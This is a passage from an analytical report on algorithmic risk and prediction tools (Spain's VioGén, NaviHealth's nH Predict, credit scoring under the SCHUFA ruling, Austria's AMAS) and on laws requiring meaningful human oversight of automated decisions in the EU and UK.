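Judges do not always follow the score. In January 2022 an officer near Madrid recorded a low risk for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. A few days later she obtained a restraining order anyway, but it did not change the level of protection the police gave her. Her husband moved in less than 500 metres away and ignored the order. Her brother-in-law told the Times that he asked her public lawyer for help and was told the police would do nothing because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after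 the assault.

### The Eticas audit

In 2018, Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit. Officials held several meetings but never accepted, so in 2021 Eticas began an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors. The researchers interviewed 31 women and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk level. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Eticas acknowledges that these percentages may not apply to everyone who reports, because the women came through a survivors' network, but their accounts show how bad information can enter the form.

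The statistical half is weaker. Eticas had no risk scores, so it used court data on 126 women who had reported a man to the police before he killed them. It counted the 71 women without a protection order as missed by the system. That share, 56%, matches the Times's figure but measures something different, because judges grant protection orders. Eticas would have counted Hemid, who had a low score and a restraining order, as a success for the algorithm.

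This undermines the audit's most alarming claim, that VioGén systematically gives lower scores to women without children. Among the women killed, 48 of the 100 mothers had received a protection order, compared with 6 of the 21 women without children. Judges may have been more willing to protect mothers, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Eticas also asserts that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as police resources allow. Resources did influence the original cutoffs, but the number of women rated medium or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed quota. The audit's most useful proposal is that officers should write down their reasons whether or not they change the score. Agreeing with the score would then take as much effort as changing it, and a judge could quote the officer's reasons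 as well as the one-word rating.

### The 2025 overhaul

The ministry signed the new rules on January 15, 2025, and they took effect on June 30. The Star reports that officials described them as a long-planned update. The most visible change is the removal of the "not appreciated" risk level. Women at that level are now classed as low risk because, according to the rulebook, the old name was inconsistent with the serious assaults that sometimes followed.

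The new label does not make the assessments more accurate. A judge can no longer write that the police saw no risk, but can still cite a low risk. In November 2024, about 85% of the roughly 100,000 active cases were already in the two lowest levels. Within the new low level, officers must reassess a woman within 60 days if a court order protects her and within 90 days if none does, so they can also take longer to reassess a woman whom a judge has refused a protection order.

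Other changes require officers to enter more information, make it easier for agencies to share it, and give each woman a personal safety plan. The first report to the judge lists every indicator as yes, no or don't know, so a careful judge can at least notice if half the answers are missing. After later reassessments, the police notify the judge only if the risk level has gone up. The rulebook states that the software does not learn from new data or change its own cutoffs.

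It is unclear whether the new version protects women better. Comparing repeat-report rates at the low level before and after June 2025 would be misleading, because that level now includes everyone who used to be rated negligible. The rate was 8% for those rated negligible and 14% for those rated low, so merging the two groups would lower the rate at the low level even if protection had not improved.

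## nH Predict and staff targets in Medicare Advantage

A Spanish police officer who overrides VioGén gives her own unit more work. Former employees of NaviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for US health insurers, say staff could lose their jobs for departing too often from a computer's prediction.

Most of what the public knows about nH Predict and the staff targets comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT who obtained NaviHealth's internal documents and interviewed former staff. UnitedHealth Group, which owns NaviHealth, rejects their conclusions. Patients' families have sued, but no court has yet decided who is right.

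### Paying for rehabilitation after hospital

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. More than half of its members are now in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed monthly sum per member, however much care the member uses, according to the Medicare Rights Center, a patients' group. An insurer that refuses to pay for a day of care therefore keeps the money it would have spent on it.

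Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and move to a *skilled nursing facility* for nursing and therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay, and Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same services. The average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

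The insurer first decides whether to pay for such a patient's admission, and later decides when to stop paying. The dispute over NaviHealth's software is mostly about when payment stops, but the best statistics are about admission decisions.

Insurers have a reasonable case for watching these stays closely. For decades, nursing homes made good profits by keeping patients as long as they could. Most patients would rather be at home, where they also run less risk of infection.

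### Past stays as a proxy for need

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date by finding similar patients among about six million earlier ones. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

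nH Predict uses how long similar people stayed as a proxy for how long they needed care, which differs. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of health cost as a proxy for need, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some people leave because they have recovered, and others because their money has run out or their insurer has stopped paying. The database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so it probably contains many stays that an insurer cut short. If NaviHealth keeps adding new stays, the ones it cut short will gradually shorten its predictions. The company has not disclosed enough about the data for outsiders to check this, and it has published no study of the software's accuracy.

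Even an accurate average recovery time is a bad deadline for ending payment. Suppose half of a group of similar patients recover in 10 days and the other half need 24, for an average of 17. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 saves nothing on the first half and cuts off the second half a week early.

Several former employees nevertheless found the software helpful for understanding a patient's condition. They objected to what managers did with the discharge date.

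### What a 1% target allows

According to the internal documents, NaviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients, so a manager whose ten patients had a total of 100 predicted days would have to keep their combined stays under 101 days to meet the 2023 target. One case manager had 27 patients when the reporters visited and had recently had 40.

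| | Predicted days | Extra time at 3% | Extra time at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient with a 17-day prediction | 17 | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 27 such patients | 459 | 13.8 days | 4.6 days |

Under the 1% target, a case manager who gets one patient an extra week exceeds the limit for all 27 patients combined, unless others leave early. Sending patients home before the predicted date can never break the target.

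NaviHealth told the reporters that it did not apply the target to any individual patient's care. The target is calculated on a case manager's total, but it allows so little slack that it still puts pressure on each decision. A case manager would often miss it by chance alone. Suppose the predictions are right on average, every patient stays exactly as long as needed, and actual stays vary around the 17-day prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager with 25 patients a month would miss the 1% target in about 46% of months. Over a whole year, she would miss it about 36% of the time, compared with 14% for the 3% target. If the predictions were too short by just one day on average, her 300 patients a year would exceed them by about 300 days in total, while the 1% target would allow 51.

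The change from 3% to 1% may have been less drastic than it looks. The 2023 document counts "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, and the 2022 document does not mention them. If one of the 27 patients goes back to hospital after three days, the total drops by 14 days, and the other 26 can stay a combined 18.6 days beyond their predictions, which is more than a 3% target without short stays would have allowed. Counting short stays also means that a case manager's figures improve when a patient gets worse and has to return to hospital.

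### Reports of discipline and the company's denial

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. An internal presentation compared case managers' results with the target month by month. Their results met the target early in 2023 and rose above it in the summer.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former case manager the reporters name. She said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing the length-of-stay target and other goals and for turning in paperwork late. Her account supports the claim that the target mattered, but it doesn't show whether NaviHealth would have fired her for missing the target alone.

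UnitedHealth said it was "false" that NaviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said that medical directors make every adverse decision based on Medicare's coverage criteria, and that the target is one of several performance measures. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that when employees missed the target, supervisors looked more closely at the reasons.

These statements are consistent with the documents, because a medical director can make the final decision while the case manager who prepares the file works under a target. The disagreement is about how much the target influenced what reached the medical director. The only accounts of that are the recollections of a few former employees and the company's denial.

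In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited the subcommittee's review of more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. All three insurers had insisted that a human makes every final denial. The senators, both vocal critics of the industry, wrote cautiously that the review had documented ways in which staff "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations.

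### From the case manager to the insurer

Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. She was right about the procedure. A case manager collects the records, runs the software and decides whether to ask for more time or recommend a denial. One of NaviHealth's physicians then approves or refuses the extra care.

A physician's review protects patients less if case managers stop requesting extensions. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted dates and 40 of them still qualify for care. With her target in mind, a case manager requests extensions for only 15 of the 40. The physician grants all 15 and signs the other 85 denials, of which 25 are wrong. UnitedHealth could truthfully say that a medical director made all 100 decisions, and the physician's record would look generous because every requested extension was granted.

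A physician who read each file from the beginning could catch the 25. In 2021, NaviHealth employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told the reporters that it did not know of the complaint and that it trains its physicians to read all the documents.

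That episode also shows that case managers' targets cannot explain every refusal. The employees had asked for extensions, some for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and physicians had refused. The targets Ross and Herman describe applied to case managers, and the physicians' incentives are unclear.

In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a Wisconsin nursing home. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. The denial came before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020, and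 former staff say the pressure to follow the software grew after the purchase. Physicians may rely on a precise-looking number even when their performance isn't measured against it.

The judge found that the denial was wrong but did not find that the software caused it. An outside reviewer with no stake in the prediction can make the same mistake. In Dolores Millam's case, the prediction was 15 days for a broken leg, and an independent Medicare contractor agreed with UnitedHealthcare's cut-off before a judge reversed it.

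In a training document, NaviHealth also told its case managers how to respond when nursing homes disagreed. If a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, they were to reply that the prediction already reflected similar patients nationwide and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the question was meant to draw out evidence. That is a fair question if the case manager wants to learn what only the nurse knows, but when the case manager has only four hours of leeway, it puts the burden of proof on the person who has actually seen the patient.

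Above the physician, responsibility is divided again, between the insurer and its contractor. Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth. The insurer declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law, and NaviHealth said that it does not use the software to make coverage determinations. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a commentary from an association of care providers, the federal agency that runs Medicare (CMS) holds insurers responsible for their contractors' compliance. Walter still had to spend her life savings while she waited for someone to enforce that responsibility.

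UnitedHealth has since reviewed its own medical policies. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops its policies and did not evaluate how staff apply them. Such a review would miss a staff target, because the people applying the written criteria can be short of time or afraid for their jobs even when the criteria are flawless.

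### When patients appeal

A patient can challenge a cut-off through an outside contractor, and an appeal usually adds several days to the stay. Lynch said supervisors tracked appeals by case manager and told her she had too many. Case managers also had a target that discouraged long stays, and the easiest way to satisfy both measures was to persuade the patient to leave without appealing. Without such a target, a count of appeals would usually discourage hasty denials.

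Patients who won an appeal could soon face another denial. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that NaviHealth could start another review. She said a new denial nearly always followed. NaviHealth replied that an obstacle to going home, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, may have been resolved by then, or that it may disagree with the contractor. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third a few days later. He came home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

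### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that press and social media accounts often give for nH Predict comes from a lawsuit that the estates of two Wisconsin patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

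The two claims cannot both be literally true. If only 0.2% of denials are appealed, appeals cannot reverse 90% of all denials, so the 90% must refer to the denials that patients appealed. Reversals would then account for 0.18% of all denials, and nobody would know how many of the rest were wrong. The 0.2% figure is also weak, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance with mostly younger members.

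The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) gives better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026). KFF also gives the inspector general's results for two more expensive kinds of care. Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate gives the share of all denials that insurers are known to have reversed.

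| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

NaviHealth denied 14% of the skilled nursing requests it handled, and the reversal rate was 97%. That reversal rate is even higher than the lawsuit's, but it concerns admission, whereas nH Predict mainly predicts the length of a stay, so it is not an error rate for the software. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth had also used the software to screen admission requests, but the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023, a year before the inspector general's data.

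The reversal rate also has the selective-labels problem. Of every 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers denied 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21. The other 98 were not appealed, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of them were mistakes. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of the denials were mistakes. The true share is probably well below the 95% reversal rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But frail patients with nobody to help them may have strong cases and never appeal.

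Some reversals may not have corrected mistakes. KFF notes that if an insurer upholds its own denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public star rating. Giving in may be cheaper when few people appeal. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, told Becker's that the inspector general had overlooked denials for missing paperwork, which a doctor could presumably fix on appeal (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*). The table fits KFF's suggestion fairly well, since insurers gave in nearly every time over skilled nursing, the cheapest kind of care, and resisted more over the other two, which cost traditional Medicare $24,000 and $43,000 a stay. The table also fits the simpler view that insurers wrongly deny a lot of skilled nursing care.

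High reversal rates also predate the staff targets. The American Hospital Association's news item *OIG* (2018) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of their appealed denials between 2014 and 2016.

Reviewing case files is a better way to judge whether denials were appropriate than counting appeals. In an earlier review, HHS OIG checked denied payment requests against the rules and found that 18% should have been paid. Most of those errors came from staff overlooking documents or from faulty claims-processing systems. HHS OIG has not yet reviewed the 2024 denials this way and cannot say whether they were appropriate, but it plans to examine a sample of files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

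None of these figures covers decisions to stop paying for a stay already under way, which are the subject of the lawsuit. Ross and Herman report that fast-track appeals against such cut-offs rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, partly because Medicare Advantage was growing. Calculating an appeal rate would require the total number of cut-offs, which the senators requested from UnitedHealthcare in July 2026, along with the number of patients who won an appeal and then received another cut-off notice.

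### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He could not do therapy for weeks. UnitedHealthcare then paid for his rehabilitation from July 1 to July 20 and stopped, although his physical therapist still noted weakness and reduced mobility. He appealed and lost, partly because he could feed himself. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry.

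The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override doctors and that it disciplined employees who departed from the tool's predictions. They cite STAT's reporting for the targets and the discipline, so the complaint is not an independent source for those claims. Filing a suit also doesn't show that its allegations are true.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed. Federal Medicare law bars many lawsuits against these insurers, but he held that it did not bar the claim that UnitedHealth broke its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. This helps the plaintiffs because they can argue that members paid for a decision by a doctor and got one by software, and they don't first have to prove how many days of therapy each person needed.

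Evidence about who really decided is mostly inside the company. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on seven categories of documents that the plaintiffs had requested, which National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) lists:

| Documents requested | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Development and use of nH Predict | Granted |
| Oversight of UnitedHealthcare's use of AI | Granted |
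| Policies and procedures for care after hospital | Granted in part |
| Investigations into the use of AI | Government investigations only |
| Employees who issued the cut-off notices | Certain names only |
| The NaviHealth acquisition and financial benefits of nH Predict | Refused |
| NaviHealth employees' incentives for using nH Predict | Refused |

The plaintiffs can therefore see documents on whether UnitedHealth designed the software "to supplant physician decision-making". HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the order also covers the cost savings behind the NaviHealth purchase, which seems to conflict with the refusal of financial data. The two accounts may describe different documents, since the judge allowed discovery about the software's "anticipated benefit".

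The court's refusal to order documents on incentives could matter more than its ruling on design documents. A company can design a prediction as a guide and later turn it into a limit by measuring staff against it. If that happened at NaviHealth, the design documents might support UnitedHealth's account, and the evidence against it would be in performance reviews and dismissal letters. The plaintiffs still have the targets that STAT published, and the order covers documents about training employees to use AI.

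The case moved toward class certification over the summer of 2026. Certification would let the families sue on behalf of a much larger group of members. Humana, which also used NaviHealth, faces a separate class action with very similar allegations. It too says only physician medical directors issue its denials.

### Rules about individual circumstances

Long before nH Predict, a federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that a nursing-home patient has a right to an individualized assessment of his need for physical therapy. The judge also held that the government cannot let its contractors use blanket rules to deny claims that might have merit.

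CMS applied the same principle to software in a rule it issued in April 2023, which took effect in January 2024. Insurers must decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. In a written reply to STAT, CMS added that insurers may use software to help predict length of stay, but may not end care based on "that prediction alone". A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

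The word "alone" leaves a gap much like the one in Wisconsin's rule on sentencing scores. A medical director can add a second reason, such as that the patient can now walk 50 feet, and an auditor reading the file can't tell how much the prediction mattered. The rule also governs the reasons for each decision, and a target for a case manager's total days is not a reason for any particular denial and appears in no patient's file. An insurer could therefore plausibly claim to follow the rule while keeping the target.

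California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides. Only a physician or another qualified, licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the act mainly protects people with other insurance. It too lets insurers set targets for their staff.

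The government has also brought similar technology into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval for care. In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. If a company finds that a request does not meet Medicare's rules, a licensed clinician must make the decision.

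CMS pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures. NaviHealth made insurers a similar offer in its early years, proposing to manage patients for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and share in any savings. Paying for results makes sense when the services really are wasteful, and the quality measures may deter careless refusals. But a WISeR company earns more when its clinicians refuse more, and it also decides how to judge those clinicians' work.

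## The SCHUFA ruling and laws that require human involvement

A US federal rule bars Medicare Advantage insurers from ending care because of a prediction "alone". European data protection law has used a similar word, "solely", since 1995, and European courts have started to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### The gap in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least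 let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Lending exposed a gap in this rule. A bank buys a score from a credit agency, an employee looks at it, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank can say that its employee made the decision, so it was not solely automated, while the agency can say that it only supplied a number. If both arguments hold, the applicant has no rights under Article 22 against either of them, even if the employee refuses everybody with a low score.

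In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so she sued, and the court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

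### When a score is a decision

In December 2023, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges went through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculates the score, so this condition was met.
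3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score is too low, banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The judges concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

Under this reading, the decision is the score, which is produced without human involvement, so the bank employee's behaviour matters only as evidence of how closely the bank follows the score. If the decision were instead the refusal of the loan, any real involvement by the employee would take it outside Article 22.

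The judges also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores.

### What the score's producer now owes

A credit agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores now needs one of the three exceptions to produce them lawfully. SCHUFA's best hope was a section of German data protection law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that section, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production, and the CJEU left that court to decide the question.

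The agency must also tell people about automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must offer human intervention. An employee of the agency could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but could not grant the loan, so the applicant would still have to go back to the bank.

Oddly, the agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks, one of which refuses nearly everyone below a cutoff while the other treats the score as a minor factor. Producing the score is then an automated decision only for the first bank's applicants. The agency could ask its customers how they use its scores, but a bank that follows them blindly has little reason to say so.

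Some complainants now pursue both companies at once. In August 2024, for example, a person represented by the privacy group noyb filed an Article 22 complaint with Austria's data protection authority against a credit agency and an energy supplier (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### The right to an explanation

An Austrian case settled what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

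In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the applicant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, an agency could tell an applicant that she scored 480, that the operator required 500, and that five years at her present address instead of one would have raised her score to 510.

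An agency that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country may not have a general rule denying access to trade secrets, as Austria did. The Wisconsin justices ruled in Loomis's case without learning how COMPAS weighs its inputs.

An explanation of this kind helps a person find a wrong entry or an objectionable input proxy. It is less useful against a badly chosen outcome proxy, because an agency can explain how it predicts default without showing that past defaults are a fair guide to whether this applicant will pay €10 a month. The explanation can also come very late. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK either an explanation or better reasons for withholding one, and more than five years later she was still litigating over what the ruling required.

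### Proving that someone draws strongly on a score

The SCHUFA ruling depends on a fact that the CJEU did not check. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because banks relied on it, and that the judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of that reliance. In other cases, somebody will have to prove such reliance.

The refusal rate for low scores is the obvious evidence, but it can mislead. Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications with low scores.

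| | Refused | Would have been refused without the score | Refusals caused by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 190 | 180 | 10 |
| Bank B | 120 | 20 | 100 |

Bank A refuses 95% of low scorers, which could count as "almost all cases", but it would have refused nearly all of them anyway because of their incomes or debts. Bank B refuses only 60% of low scorers, but the score changed half of its decisions. A court that looked only at refusal rates would wrongly apply Article 22 to Bank A instead of Bank B.

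Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants for Virginia's sentencing tool, or from hiding the score in a random share of cases. An applicant is unlikely to obtain the data for the first test, and only the bank can run the second. A log of overrides would also help if it recorded what the employee knew and whether an override needed approval.

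If European law applied to the American cases in this report, the test would give different results for different cases. ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, so the tool's output would probably count as a decision even though an officer signed each one. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, overrode most recommendations to release. Virginia's case is harder to classify because the score clearly influenced judges but changed the outcome for only about six in 100 offenders near the cutoff.

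### Austria's score for jobseekers

In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another used it. Within two weeks, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied the ruling to a public agency that both produced and used its score.

The Austrian employment service developed a tool, AMAS, to estimate a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a set number of days within a set period. Its inputs included age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and earlier career, but not motivation, debt, addiction or housing. The tool sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects, and a counsellor discussed the result with the jobseeker before making the final decision on the group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group could still use 90–95%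 of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

The data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020, before its use was due to become compulsory. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, lifted the ban that December because counsellors made the final decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling, reasoning that the banks in the SCHUFA case had also made the final decision. The lower court had found that guidelines and training would stop counsellors from adopting the tool's result unquestioningly. The higher court accepted that, with these measures, the classification might not rest solely on the tool, but said the tool could still be decisive. It sent the case back for findings on what other factors counsellors considered and how much those factors counted.

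This extended the SCHUFA ruling considerably. One of the CJEU's reasons was that the party making the decision cannot explain the score, which doesn't apply to an agency that built its own tool. But if a worker routinely accepts the score, the jobseeker is in much the same position whichever organisation produced it.

In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land reports that counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker first, were trained to assess prospects independently and could correct the tool's result. The software could not reverse their corrections. Managers tracked these corrections so they could step in if a counsellor routinely accepted the tool's results. The judges described counsellors as "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service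 (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could bring only an extraordinary appeal.

These safeguards require much more than a signature on a form. But in the passages PPC Land quotes, the judges relied on the agency's instructions and controls, and on a lack of "indications" that counsellors would treat the tool as decisive. That is weaker evidence than a record of what counsellors did during the pilot, which had begun in late 2018. NaviHealth also trains its physicians to read every document, but a supervisor there said that one of them wasn't necessarily doing so. The employment service had to delete all its AMAS data and has abandoned the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, so better evidence may no longer exist.

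### A decision has to exist

A later Austrian ruling makes the SCHUFA test harder for individuals to use. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. Two years later he asked the credit agency about the data it held on him. The Federal Administrative Court eventually ruled that the agency owed him an explanation, because its scores were a decisive factor in how its customers dealt with people.

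In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this man, or that the score had shaped it. The agency had mocked the idea that its score need only have contributed to a decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time", and the judges agreed that the possibility of such a contribution was not enough.

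This is a natural reading of a law about decisions, but it reopens part of the gap that the CJEU wanted to close. The man needs to know what the mail-order company did with his score before he can make the credit agency explain it. The company could have refused to let him pay by invoice because of the agency's score or one from its own group's credit agency, or it may not have refused him at all. The company has the evidence, and he may not know there was anything to ask about.

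### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR applies once a decision affects somebody. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also regulates how companies design high-risk systems, which include many used for credit, recruitment, public benefits and policing.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

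- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

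These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The requirement on automation bias is modest. A provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, and a deployer could probably meet much of the rest with a training course. Neither has to show that overseers catch errors. The word "authority" in Article 26 could impose a stronger requirement. If an employee may override scores but expects to lose her job for doing so often, her authority is only formal, and a court could reasonably say so.

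Spain's VioGén may be a test case for the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to override high-risk systems. The Act lists systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, and Spanish officers can raise a VioGén risk level but never lower it. The ministry could argue that a one-way override is appropriate when the danger is that a woman will be killed. It could also argue that the Act doesn't apply because a questionnaire with fixed weights is not AI.

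### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

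The Act also relaxed the rule that depends on this test. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions as long as they inform the person, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A lender that fails the test can therefore usually keep automating its decisions if it gives applicants these safeguards.

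In its guidance on AI, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains some of what "meaningful" human involvement requires. Reviewers should weigh a recommendation alongside other information rather than apply it routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

| Law | What it asks | Who mainly carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Does the recipient draw strongly on the score? | Whoever produces the score |
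| UK Act of 2025 | Was a person meaningfully involved in the decision? | Whoever makes the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can trained people with authority oversee the system? | The provider and the deployer |

Suppose a lender's employee spends one minute on each file and refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency has probably made an automated decision about those applicants. In Britain, the lender has probably made one but the agency seems not to have, because the test applies to the person taking the decision and SCHUFA does not bind British courts. Under the AI Act, the lender might comply fully if the employee is well trained and free to disagree with the score.

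### Green's case against human oversight

All three laws assume that a person can make an algorithm safer by checking its output, but Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people usually cannot. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned criminal risk scores or Allegheny County's screening tool.

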